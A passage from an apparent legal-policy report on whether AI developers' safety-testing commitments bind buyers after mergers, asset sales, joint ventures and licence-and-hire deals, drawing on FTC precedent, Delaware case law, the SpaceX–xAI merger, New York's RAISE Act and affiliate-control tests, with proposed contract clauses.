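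A contract claim depends on whether the buyer agreed to the seller's promise. Section 5 applies to the buyer's own conduct, so the FTC can act without proving that the promise passed to the buyer. A buyer's use of data may itself be unfair or deceptive if it departs from the terms on which people provided the data. A buyer that repeats the seller's assurances, as Zuckerberg did, is also responsible for making them.

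The FTC's main precedent is *Gateway Learning* (2004). Gateway told customers that it would not share their information, then changed its policy and shared information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. In a 2015 article for businesses, *Mergers and privacy promises*, the agency wrote that the same rules apply when one company acquires another. This is a reasonable extension, but Gateway had no new owner, and the company settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

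The theory works best for data already collected, because a consumer who has handed over data cannot make that decision again. It works less well for new data, because a user who continues after clear notice of a new policy has not been misled about it. Under the FTC's 2015 article, a company accordingly needs opt-in consent to make a material change to how it uses old data, but only has to give prominent notice and some choice for new data.

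AI safety commitments mostly concern the future. If A, after Move 1, advertises a model as having passed tests that A never ran, that is a false statement about a past event, which section 5 covers well. But if A's new owner announces that A will stop testing its models from next year, customers know the truth and can leave, so the FTC has little left to call deceptive. Existing customers who paid in advance because of the testing promise might have a complaint, but people who never used the model are not consumers of anything A sold, even though the model could still harm them.

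Move 2 is harder still. WhatsApp's users supplied the data that Facebook wanted under a promise, whereas nobody gave A its model weights in reliance on a safety framework. A buyer that takes only the weights and makes no claims about testing has therefore not misused anything that consumers entrusted to A. Even where the FTC has a good case, a first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and private citizens cannot sue under section 5.

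### What a consent order adds

An FTC consent order is often more valuable than the original promise. It normally binds the company and its "successors and assigns". It typically lasts for 20 years and requires the company to report mergers, sales and similar changes to the agency.

Facebook had been under such an order since 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking earlier privacy promises. The order prohibited Facebook and its subsidiaries from misrepresenting how they protected personal information. WhatsApp was not involved in the original case, but the order covered it once Facebook owned it. Rich wrote that the penalty could be up to $16,000 per violation, a figure that has since risen above $50,000. Because WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users, the order was a much more serious threat than section 5 alone.

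If A's promise to test its models were in an order of this kind, A would still owe the duty after Move 1, and its new owner could not cancel it. After Move 2, the FTC could argue that the buyer of the weights was a successor or assign. It could not argue this if the promise were only in a published policy. But such an order usually follows an alleged violation, so a developer that has kept its promises until the sale is unlikely to be under one. The agency must also choose to enforce the order. In 2016, the FTC had an existing order, its own official's written warning and a detailed complaint, and WhatsApp's new terms still took effect.

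## Successors-and-assigns clauses in mergers and asset sales

The words "successors and assigns", which the FTC puts in its consent orders, also appear near the end of most commercial contracts. A typical clause reads:

> This agreement binds and benefits the parties and their respective successors and permitted assigns.

"Binds" refers to duties and "benefits" to rights. A successor takes over a party's business or legal identity, while an assign is someone to whom a party has transferred the contract. "Permitted" limits assigns to those the rest of the contract allows, usually with the other party's written consent.

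Even if A's contract with the outside body had included this clause, the clause alone would not bind a buyer that had not signed the contract. That buyer would be a nonparty, like the agency in *Waffle House*. The clause helps to show that the duty was not personal to A and could pass to someone else, but the duty passes only if the buyer agrees to take it on or a rule of law imposes it. Many American courts infer such an agreement when a buyer accepts an assignment of a whole contract, but the buyer in Move 2, the asset sale, accepts no assignment.

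### The default rule in a merger

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 259 of its corporation law, the debts, liabilities and duties of a company that disappears in a merger attach to the survivor, as if the survivor had contracted them itself. If A merged into a rival and ceased to exist, the rival would owe A's testing duty even if the contract did not mention successors.

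The scope of the rival's testing duty is less clear. A promised to test "every new model", and the rival may have a dozen models of its own in training. Read literally, the promise now covers all of them. A court might well limit it to models that come from A's work, since neither party had the rival's products in mind. A drafter can avoid the dispute by defining which models the duty covers after a transfer.

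Section 259 does not help with Move 1, the reverse triangular merger, because the subsidiary that disappears had no duties to pass on. The buyer becomes A's shareholder, not its successor.

### Anti-assignment clauses and *Meso Scale*

Many contracts also forbid either party to assign them without the other's consent. Drafters often add the words "by operation of law or otherwise" to include transfers that happen automatically under a statute, as in a merger. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these words covered a reverse triangular merger. The leading Delaware case on the question involved medical testing technology.

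In 1992 IGEN gave the healthcare group Roche an exclusive but narrow licence to use a method of detecting substances by making them emit light, according to Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*. The companies rearranged their rights in 2003, when IGEN moved assets into a new company, BioVeris. Meso Scale, which claimed rights in the same technology, was a party to the 2003 agreements. One of them barred assignment by operation of law without consent. Roche bought BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger in 2007. Meso Scale sued in 2010, according to Midpage. It argued that the merger had assigned BioVeris's rights without Meso Scale's consent, and that Roche was selling products outside its licensed field.

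In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Rules That a Reverse Triangular Merger May Constitute an Assignment by Operation of Law* gives as one reason that BioVeris could no longer act as an independent watchdog over Roche's use of the technology once Roche owned it. BioVeris kept its contractual rights but no longer had any reason to use them against its owner. A developer could likewise neutralise an outside evaluator by buying it.

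The court ruled for Roche in February 2013. It reasoned that a merger does not generally assign assets "that began as property of the surviving entity and continued to be such", as quoted by BakerHostetler. The court added that Meso Scale could have negotiated a change-of-control clause. The decision contradicted two federal district court rulings on California and New Jersey law, according to Law360's *Delaware Rethinks Reverse Triangular Mergers* (2013). The result may therefore depend on which state's law governs the contract.

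An anti-assignment clause would not help A's outside body much under either set of rulings. In Move 1, there is no assignment under Delaware law. In Move 2, A sells the weights but does not assign the contract. The clause would apply if A merged into a rival and disappeared, but then the body would probably want to consent, because the surviving company would owe the testing duty by law.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

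SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in two steps on 2 February 2026. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), a SpaceX subsidiary first merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which survived under SpaceX's ownership, a reverse triangular merger as in Move 1. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. ceased to exist when it merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

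The parties chose this form partly for tax reasons. It also kept xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts in a subsidiary, separate from SpaceX, and avoided any duty to repay xAI's bondholders immediately, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). The corporate lawyer Gary Simon told Reuters that in such a deal "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent". By the same reasoning, a target's testing duty would not necessarily become a duty of the parent.

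The second step matters for any contract that X.AI Holdings Corp. had signed itself. That company ceased to exist, so its contracts passed to the LLC by operation of law. If a contract prohibited such a transfer, *Meso Scale* would be a weaker defence against the counterparty. Contracts signed by companies further down the group stayed with those companies.

The merger agreement has an article on tax treatment but none on safety. It also gives rights only to the parties and their successors and permitted assigns, so an outsider could not have enforced a safety promise even if the agreement had contained one.

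xAI did restate its safety commitments after the deal. Its last framework before the merger, xAI (2025), set two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June, almost five months after the merger. It makes the commitments in the name of xAI LLC, does not mention SpaceX and contains no numerical limits.

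The new framework is stronger in other ways. xAI promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its security goal now covers state-sponsored attackers, while the earlier version claimed only to stop non-state thieves. There is no evidence that the merger caused the limits to disappear. The new text closely follows the European Union's code of practice, and xAI had always reserved the right to revise its framework. Still, SpaceX, which now controls xAI, has not made any of these promises itself.

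SpaceX similarly told investors that its xAI subsidiary faced regulatory risk from the California, New York and EU laws on AI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Before the combined company went public, a group of AI safety nonprofits raised xAI's practices in a letter about the company. One of the letter's backers, Page Hedley, told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". SpaceX's investors could press the parent company about these practices, but the framework does not give them or anyone else a claim against the company.

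### The default rule in an asset sale

A company that buys assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities, but American courts recognise four exceptions. The table applies them to Move 2, assuming an unrelated company pays A a fair price in cash.

| Exception | What a court looks for | Result in Move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed to take on the duty, in words or by its conduct | Fails if the sale agreement excludes A's contract |
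| De facto merger | The seller's shareholders become owners of the buyer, the seller closes down, and the business continues | Fails, because A's shareholders get no stake in the buyer and A still exists |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is the old company in a new form, with the same owners and managers | Fails |
| Fraud | The parties made the sale to escape the seller's obligations | Fails without strong evidence of that purpose |

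The outside body would have a good argument for mere continuation if A's own shareholders set up the new company, moved the weights into it and closed A. The argument for a de facto merger would improve if the buyer paid in its own shares, although Delaware courts apply that exception narrowly. A lawyer who wants to avoid both exceptions can have the buyer pay cash and leave A in existence as a nearly empty company.

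Even if the outside body's claim succeeds, a court might make the buyer pay damages for A's past breaches without making it run A's testing programme. Courts developed the exceptions mainly to decide who must pay for debts and injuries the seller has already caused, whereas the outside body wants the buyer to run tests in future, on models that A may never have seen.

Some areas of law make it easier to hold a buyer liable for the seller's obligations. California lets people injured by a defective product sue a company that bought the product line and continued it, and labour law has its own test, based on whether the work continues. But a free-and-clear sale in bankruptcy can remove claims that would otherwise follow the assets.

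### The successor-obligor covenant

Bond investors do not rely on these exceptions. They lend for years to a company that may later sell its business, and they want the business to remain responsible for the debt. Their contracts usually contain a successor-obligor covenant, in which the borrower promises not to merge into another company, or sell all or substantially all of its assets, unless the other company assumes the debt in a written agreement with the bondholders' trustee.

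This covenant avoids the main weakness of a successors-and-assigns clause because it restricts the borrower selling the assets, which signed the contract. A buyer that wants the assets then has a reason to sign too. If the sale goes ahead without the buyer's signature, the borrower is in default and the bondholders can demand immediate repayment.

*Sharon Steel v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (1982) concerned the limits of the covenant. UV Industries, which had issued bonds at low interest rates, decided in 1979 to liquidate. It sold its electrical business, which had produced 81% of its operating profit, to one buyer and its oil and gas properties to another. Sharon Steel then bought what was left, mainly a metals business that had produced 13% of the profit, along with UV's remaining cash. Sharon also wanted to take over the bonds, because interest rates had risen and new borrowing would have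 cost more. It argued that it had bought substantially all of the assets that UV still owned.

The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It compared the remaining assets sold to Sharon with everything UV had owned when it adopted its plan to liquidate, and found that they were not "substantially all" of UV's assets. The bonds could not pass to Sharon, and the bondholders were entitled to repayment. The court also treated the covenant as standard wording that should mean the same thing in every bond contract. A drafter who borrows it for a safety commitment gets a settled interpretation, but judges developed that interpretation for debts.

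The parties' motives would be reversed in an AI case. Sharon wanted to take on the obligation and the creditors objected, whereas a buyer of A's weights would probably prefer to avoid the testing duty. The remedy would also differ, because bondholders who get their money back have lost little, but money cannot replace testing. The outside body would need an order stopping the sale.

### "Substantially all" when the main asset is a file

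No fixed percentage defines "substantially all". Delaware courts have interpreted the phrase most often in disputes over whether a sale needs a shareholder vote, and they look at both the share of assets sold and the importance of those assets to the business. In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), the court held that a subsidiary with about 51% of a company's assets met the standard. In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), the court held that newspapers worth somewhat more than half of the company did not meet it, and the judge stressed that the phrase means essentially everything.

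For A, the answer depends heavily on how a court measures value. Suppose A owns computers worth $10 billion and a buyer would pay $40 billion for its weights. The weights make up 80% of the total at market price, but their share might be close to zero at book value, because American accounting rules generally require companies to record research costs as expenses rather than assets. A court that looked at what the business needs to operate would probably side with the outside body, since a developer without its model has little left to sell.

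Copying weights creates a harder problem. UV no longer had an electrical business after selling it, but A can sell a copy of its weights and keep the original. A could then argue that it has not disposed of any asset, let alone substantially all of them, even though a second company can now run the model without having promised anything.

The value of weights also changes quickly. A model that was nearly all of A's value in January may be a small part of it by December, after A has trained a better one. A could then sell the older model, which could still be dangerous, without coming near the threshold. A covenant for AI should therefore apply to the transfer of any covered model or copy of one, whatever fraction of the company's value it represents.

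### The transfer clause in New York's RAISE Act

A legislature can bind a buyer without the buyer's agreement, and New York briefly adopted a rule for doing so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. A company that only bought a model would not have met this definition. But if a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer.

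The Act's duties would then have applied to the buyer itself. The buyer would have needed a written safety protocol before it deployed the model, and could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the buyer would have written its own protocol and would not have had to adopt A's.

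The transfer clause applied only if the seller kept none of the rights, so it would not have applied if A had sold its weights but kept a licence to use them for research. A would have remained the large developer of a model it no longer controlled, while the buyer might have had no duties. Companies often keep such a licence for ordinary commercial reasons, so this could have happened without any plan to avoid the law.

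The clause may have been meant mainly to stop a company from obtaining an exempt model from a university. It came straight after an exemption for universities engaged in academic research, and Baker McKenzie (2025) discussed the two together. But the text applied to any "person" who transferred a model, so a court would have had good reason to apply it to A.

The amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the transfer clause. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The new article uses California's definition of a frontier developer, which depends on who trained the model, and no provision transfers that status to a buyer. Baker McKenzie had expected the original Act to take effect on 19 March, in which case the clause was in force for eight days at most.

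The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that only use, deploy, license or host models developed by others are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The buyer in Move 2 could argue that it is one of these companies.

That leaves the disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that California has no equivalent. The daily penalty applies to "any person" who deploys a large frontier model without a required statement. But the Act requires statements only from large developers, so a buyer that has trained no models may not need one. New York's new AI office can make rules and could ask for more information about transfers, but it probably could not classify the buyer as a developer,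 because the legislature has defined that term.

### A stronger clause for Developer A

A drafter can combine the bond covenant's restriction on the seller with New York's focus on the model. In the version below, the Evaluator is the outside body, and a Covered Model is any model that A has trained or begun to train.

> 1. A will not transfer the weights of a Covered Model, give anyone a copy of them, or grant anyone an exclusive right to use them, unless the recipient has first promised, in a signed agreement with the Evaluator, to perform this contract for that model and every model derived from it, and to require the same of anyone to whom it passes the weights.
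> 2. A will not sign a merger agreement unless the surviving company, and any company that will control it, has first made the same promise for all Covered Models.
> 3. A will give the Evaluator 30 days' notice of any such transaction and a copy of each signed promise.
> 4. A's own duties continue for every model of which it keeps a copy or to which it keeps any other right.
> 5. If A or a related company gains control of the Evaluator, the Evaluator's rights pass to a substitute named in this contract.
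> 6. Clause 1 does not apply to a contractor that holds a copy only to host or test the model for A.

In Move 2, A breaks its contract if the buyer doesn't sign. The notice period gives the Evaluator time to ask a court to stop the sale. SpaceX and xAI agreed in their merger contract that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that neither side would have to post a bond to get an injunction. A and the Evaluator could copy both terms.

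The clause also puts some pressure on a buyer that refuses to sign. In most American states, a person who knowingly induces another to break a contract can be liable for interfering with it. A buyer's lawyers normally read the seller's important contracts before a sale, so the buyer would find it hard to deny knowing about the clause. An interference claim is much weaker against a later purchaser that did not know of the promise.

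Move 1 is different because A's shareholders give up control. Clause 2 works there because A has to sign the merger agreement, as X.AI Holdings Corp. did. It would not work if the buyer bought the shares directly from A's shareholders, since A might not have to sign anything.

The buyer will probably pay less for a model that comes with a testing duty, so A's investors and lenders may object. To limit this loss, the draft requires only a promise from the buyer and gives the Evaluator no veto over who the buyer is. It also exempts the buyer's unrelated models, because a large rival might accept outside tests of A's model and its descendants but would be unlikely to accept them for everything it builds.

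## Defining affiliates by ownership share or by actual control

The draft clause for A covers models that A has trained or begun to train. In Move 3, the joint venture trains the next model, so A can lend it staff and computers without breaking the contract. The obvious fix is for A to promise that "A and its affiliates" will test their models. Whether that promise covers the venture depends on how the contract defines an affiliate. It can use a fixed share of ownership, such as 50% (a bright-line test), or look at who actually runs the company (a functional test).

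### Ownership thresholds in sanctions and export controls

The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and companies under sanctions, which it calls blocked persons. To stop them from trading through subsidiaries that are not on the sanctions list, OFAC also blocks any entity in which blocked persons own half or more, directly or indirectly. This 50 Percent Rule applies automatically, so a bank with an accurate ownership chart can work out for itself whether an entity is blocked.

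Before August 2014, OFAC did not combine different blocked persons' stakes in a company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014), so two blocked persons could each own 30% of a company without those stakes blocking it. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), their combined 60% blocks the company, whether or not they cooperate.

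The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar test in September 2025. BIS keeps the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. For many years, the restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS listed them separately, as Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* explains. The Wire China reported that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by listed companies. The data company WireScreen estimated that this raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. A's contract has the same gap that the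 rule was meant to close, because it names only A.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, following a trade truce with China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will apply again after that date unless BIS acts first.

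A newer BIS rule on AI chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, does not depend on an ownership percentage. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these include any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting computers through a subsidiary in another country.

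### Chains of companies and combined stakes

If A owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a laboratory, A's share of the laboratory's profits is 36% (0.6 × 0.6). A 50% ownership test based on the multiplied stakes would not cover the laboratory.

OFAC counts an entity's whole stake in a company, without multiplying percentages, if blocked persons own at least half of the entity. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces OFAC's published answers on this point. A owns enough of the holding company for its entire 60% stake to count, so the laboratory is an affiliate under this method. The method suits a safety commitment because A can normally elect the holding company's directors, who decide how to vote its shares in the laboratory.

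However, the method has an abrupt cutoff. If A owned 49% of the holding company and the holding company owned all of the laboratory, OFAC's method would count none of A's stake, even though A's share of the profits would rise from 36% to 49%.

Now suppose two investors each hold 30% of a laboratory and many small shareholders own the rest. American rules give at least four different answers about who controls it:

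- Under OFAC's rule, the stakes add up to 60%, but only if both investors are blocked persons.
- Under bank holding company law, each investor controls the laboratory, because each has more than 25% of the votes.
- Under an arms-export rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Affiliate*, an investor with 25% or more is the presumed controller only if nobody else holds as much. The two investors therefore cancel each other out.
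- Under the rule for national-security reviews of foreign investment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, it depends on whether they cooperate. In that rule's own example, five foreign investors with 10% each control a company if they vote as a block, but not if they have no arrangement to act together.

OFAC can ignore whether blocked persons act together because it aims to stop them from benefiting from property, however they vote. A safety commitment is about who decides whether to test and release a model. If two investors in a laboratory, A and B, have both promised to test, it is fair to add their stakes together, since neither can object to the laboratory having to do the same. If only A has promised, the contract should count B's stake only when the two act together. Otherwise A could be responsible for a laboratory that it has no power to direct.

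### Control without a majority

American securities law defines an affiliate by control, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of terms* (2011) defines control as the power, held directly or indirectly, to direct a company's "management and policies". The power can come from votes, a contract or anything else, with no minimum shareholding. Being a director or a 10% shareholder is only one relevant fact, according to Securities Law Blog's *Who Is An Affiliate And Why Does It Matter* (2023), and family, business or social ties can count too. If a group can jointly affect a company's management, each member is a controlling person.

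Bank holding company law combines numbers with a looser standard. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) describes three ways in which one company can control another:

1. It has at least 25% of any class of voting shares.
2. It controls the election of a majority of the directors.
3. It exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

Congress added the controlling influence test in 1970, out of concern that an investor could stay below the other two thresholds and still direct a bank. One federal appeals court held that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

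This left large minority investors unsure of their position, so the Fed has published presumptions of control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), it presumes control if an investor holds a third of a company's total equity, consolidates the company in its accounts, or has a contract that gives it significant influence over general management. Below 25% of the votes, an investor's business dealings with the company can also trigger a presumption:

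| Investor's share of votes | Share of the company's revenue or expenses that triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% |

Shared managers can also indicate control. An investor with 5% of the votes is presumed to control a company if the company's chief executive is one of the investor's employees.

Accounting rules have their own test of control, because a company must include the businesses it controls in its financial statements. Shareholder votes are a poor guide to control for some entities, which accountants call variable interest entities. According to the accounting firm PwC, a company consolidates such an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. A lender or guarantor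 can meet this test without owning any shares. A flowchart in BDO's *Control and Consolidation* shows that there may also be no one who meets it.

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how far these tests can diverge. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would build the centre through a joint venture, 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta manages the construction and the property. It will also lease the whole campus, initially for four years, according to Verdict's *Meta, Blue Owl Capital create JV for Hyperion data centre campus*. Meta decided that it did not have to consolidate the venture's debt. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but flagged it as a critical audit matter, which means that it required especially difficult judgement.

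The bank presumptions do not apply to Meta, but they would probably lead to the opposite result. If Meta's remaining 20% carries votes, they would limit its business with the venture to 2% of revenue, and Meta's rent is likely to be most of the venture's revenue. Hyperion is a building project, so no safety commitment depended on the result, but two AI developers could set up a training venture in much the same way.

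### Move 3 under each test

In Move 3, A holds 49% of the venture and its partner holds 51%. A 50% test does not cover the venture, even though A supplies the people and machines that produce the model. The Affiliates Rule would treat a stake of this size as a "red flag" that calls for further checks, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, but the stake alone would not bring the venture under the rule.

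A 25% test easily covers the venture. A could cut its voting stake to 20%, but if the venture pays A for staff and computing power, those payments would far exceed 2% of the venture's expenses. To escape the business presumptions, A would have to cut its stake below 5%.

The securities test is harder to apply. The partner normally elects most of the board, so it has the better claim to control. But if the venture agreement lets A's head of research decide what to train and when, A also has power over the venture's policies by contract. The accounting test would also depend on who directs the training, since a 49% owner has a significant share of the profits and losses.

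The Code of Federal Regulations' *Affiliate*, in its version for companies excluded from federal funding, comes closest to the facts of Move 3. It lists shared facilities, equipment and employees as signs of control. These signs show that two companies are closely connected, but not which one controls the other.

| Test | 60% of 60% | Two investors at 30% each | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ownership, with stakes added together | Yes | Yes, if both have made the promise | No |
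| 25% of votes | Yes | Yes, each of them | Yes |
| Power to direct management and policies | Normally yes | Yes, if they act together | Arguable |
| Accounting consolidation | Normally yes | Usually no | Depends on who directs the training |

### Affiliates in California's SB 53

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person directly or indirectly "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. This closely follows the securities rule, except that SB 53 does not define control. Given the similar wording, a court could naturally borrow the definition from securities law, but a developer that wanted a narrower reading could argue that control means a majority of the votes.

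The definition matters mainly for the law's $500 million threshold, which applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Suppose the venture in Move 3 had no revenue that year, its partner had $200 million and A had $400 million. The partner almost certainly controls the venture. If A does not control it, the total is $200 million and the venture has only the lighter duties. If A also controls it, the total is $600 million and the venture must publish and follow a safety framework.

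Counting an affiliate's revenue does not place a duty on the affiliate. SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total, but owning xAI does not make SpaceX a frontier developer, so SpaceX does not have to publish a framework. The venture in Move 3 would likewise write its own framework and would not have to adopt A's. The revenue rule still prevents a rich group from avoiding the heavier duties by training its next model in a new subsidiary with no sales.

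### Certainty and coverage

Everyone can apply an ownership threshold before a deal closes, but an owner can sell just enough shares to fall below it. OFAC warns that it may take action against companies in which blocked persons hold significant stakes below the threshold, or that they control in some other way. The Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in the energy group En+ from about 70% to below 45%, but OFAC lifted its sanctions on the company in 2019 only after En+ had also agreed to limits on his votes and changes to its board.

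An ownership test can also misidentify who controls a company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new public benefit corporation and the OpenAI nonprofit about 26%. Neither would count as a controller under a 50% test, and both might under a 25% test. Yet the nonprofit, with the slightly smaller stake, appoints the directors.

A functional test handles such cases better but makes ordinary investment riskier. Some commenters on the Fed's rule argued that low thresholds would discourage banks from investing in young technology companies. In practice, the Fed's flexible standard also works partly as a set of numerical thresholds. Goodwin (2019) noted that formal control proceedings are rare and that investors often treat the Fed's presumptions as bright lines, structuring their deals to stay below them.

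A's outside body is also not a regulator. Investors can consult the Fed's staff before a deal, but a dispute over A's contract would go to a judge and could take months, while the venture could release its model within weeks. A also has most of the evidence, such as the venture agreement and the staffing plans. The contract should therefore put the burden on A to prove that it does not control the venture.

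### A hybrid definition for Developer A

The foreign-investment rule is a good starting point for the control factors because it lists the decisions that matter, including selling a company's main assets, closing its research facilities, setting policy on its confidential technical information, and dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology. Under the rule, an investor with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, but an investor with 13% and one seat on a seven-member board does not if its only other rights are standard minority shareholder protections.

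For an AI developer, four powers seem most important. Anyone who can copy the weights can run the model without the promised tests. A company that can withdraw the computers can stop a training run. Whoever appoints the research leaders influences which risks they take seriously. A company with a veto over releases can decide when a model is ready. The draft below combines these powers with ownership thresholds.

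> 1. A Covered Affiliate is a company that trains, holds or releases a frontier model and that controls A, is under A's control, or shares a controller with A.
> 2. A company controls another if it has at least 50% of the other's votes or profits, directly or through companies it controls.
> 3. The parties will presume control if a company has at least 25% of another's votes or profits, or any two of these powers over the other: (a) to copy, change or move model weights; (b) to withdraw a quarter or more of the computing power used for training; (c) to appoint or remove the leaders of research or safety; (d) to order or veto a release.
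> 4. The presumption stands until A shows that the company cannot direct how the other trains, tests or releases models.
> 5. Stakes count together if their holders act together or have all made this promise to the Evaluator.
> 6. Powers that a company has only in order to host or evaluate a model, or to enforce a safety commitment, do not count.

In Move 3, A's 49% share triggers the presumption. A could rebut it by showing that the partner alone decides how the venture trains and releases models, but that would be difficult if A's own researchers make those decisions. Unlike OFAC's method, the draft also covers the laboratory below a 49%-owned holding company, unless A can show that it has no say there.

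Without Clause 6, the definition would wrongly treat some of A's partners as affiliates. The Evaluator can veto A's releases, and if it also had a copy of the weights for testing, it would have two of the four powers and be presumed to control A. A cloud provider could be misclassified in the same way. Such partners may need safety duties of their own, but calling them affiliates is the wrong way to impose those duties.

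The numbers in the draft are judgement calls. A 10% threshold would cover more ventures, but A would also have to explain its relationship with many ordinary investors. Clause 1 limits the burden by leaving out companies with no frontier models, so a pension fund that owned 30% of A would have no testing duties. The draft does not cover the rival in Move 4, which has a licence and most of A's former researchers but no shares in A and no power over A's releases.

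### A parent that never signed

Defining affiliates in a commitment does not bind them. If A promises that "A and its affiliates" will test their models, an affiliate that has not signed owes the outside body nothing. A court would probably read the words as A's own promise that its affiliates will run the tests, which would make A liable if they do not.

This works well for subsidiaries, because A can give them instructions, but badly for a parent. After Move 1, A cannot make the buyer test anything, and the buyer may be content to let A pay any damages a court awards. Lawyers often avoid the problem by limiting the promise to "controlled affiliates", a phrase also found in OpenAI's agreement with California's Attorney General. The promisor can then keep its promise, but the promise doesn't cover the parent or the parent's other subsidiaries.

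Legislation can bind a parent company without its signature. A company that gains control of a bank automatically comes under the Fed's supervision. It must submit to examinations, meet capital requirements, limit its other business and serve as a source of financial strength for the bank. Neither California nor New York has put comparable duties on the parent of an AI developer.

The draft clause for asset sales and mergers already requires a buyer to sign before A agrees to a merger. If a parent gains control without signing, the contract can still restrict A. A could promise in advance not to give weights, researchers or computing power to any Covered Affiliate that has not signed the testing agreement. A buyer that wanted to combine A's work with its own would then have a reason to sign.

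The buyer could instead order A to break this promise, and the outside body would then have to seek an injunction. In federal court, an injunction against A also binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in active concert or participation" with A. If the buyer helped A defy the injunction, it would risk contempt of court, but it would still have no duty to test models that it builds without A's help.

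## Defining the work when staff and licences move but the company does not

In Move 4, a rival licenses A's model and hires most of A's researchers, but A keeps its contract with the outside body. Large technology companies have made a series of such deals since 2024. Lawyers call them reverse acquihires. An acquihire is the purchase of a company to get its staff, but in these deals the large company hires the staff without buying their employer.

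### Licence-and-hire deals since 2024

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire team of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. In a separate agreement, it paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The regulator removed the prices from its published decision, but U.S. senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) put the total at about $650 million. Inflection kept Pi, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Five months after the hiring, it announced a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power.

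Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, another chatbot company, in August 2024. It took a licence and hired the two co-founders and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its platform but filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

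The table shows four later deals. Warren and colleagues describe the three from 2025. The fourth involves Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models, as Dina reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026).

| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion for a 49% stake | The chief executive and other leading staff | A data-labelling company that soon cut 200 jobs and lost major customers |
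| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and the research team | The rest of the business, which Cognition AI bought the same month |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | A chip company with new leaders, worth $3.5 billion by August 2026 |
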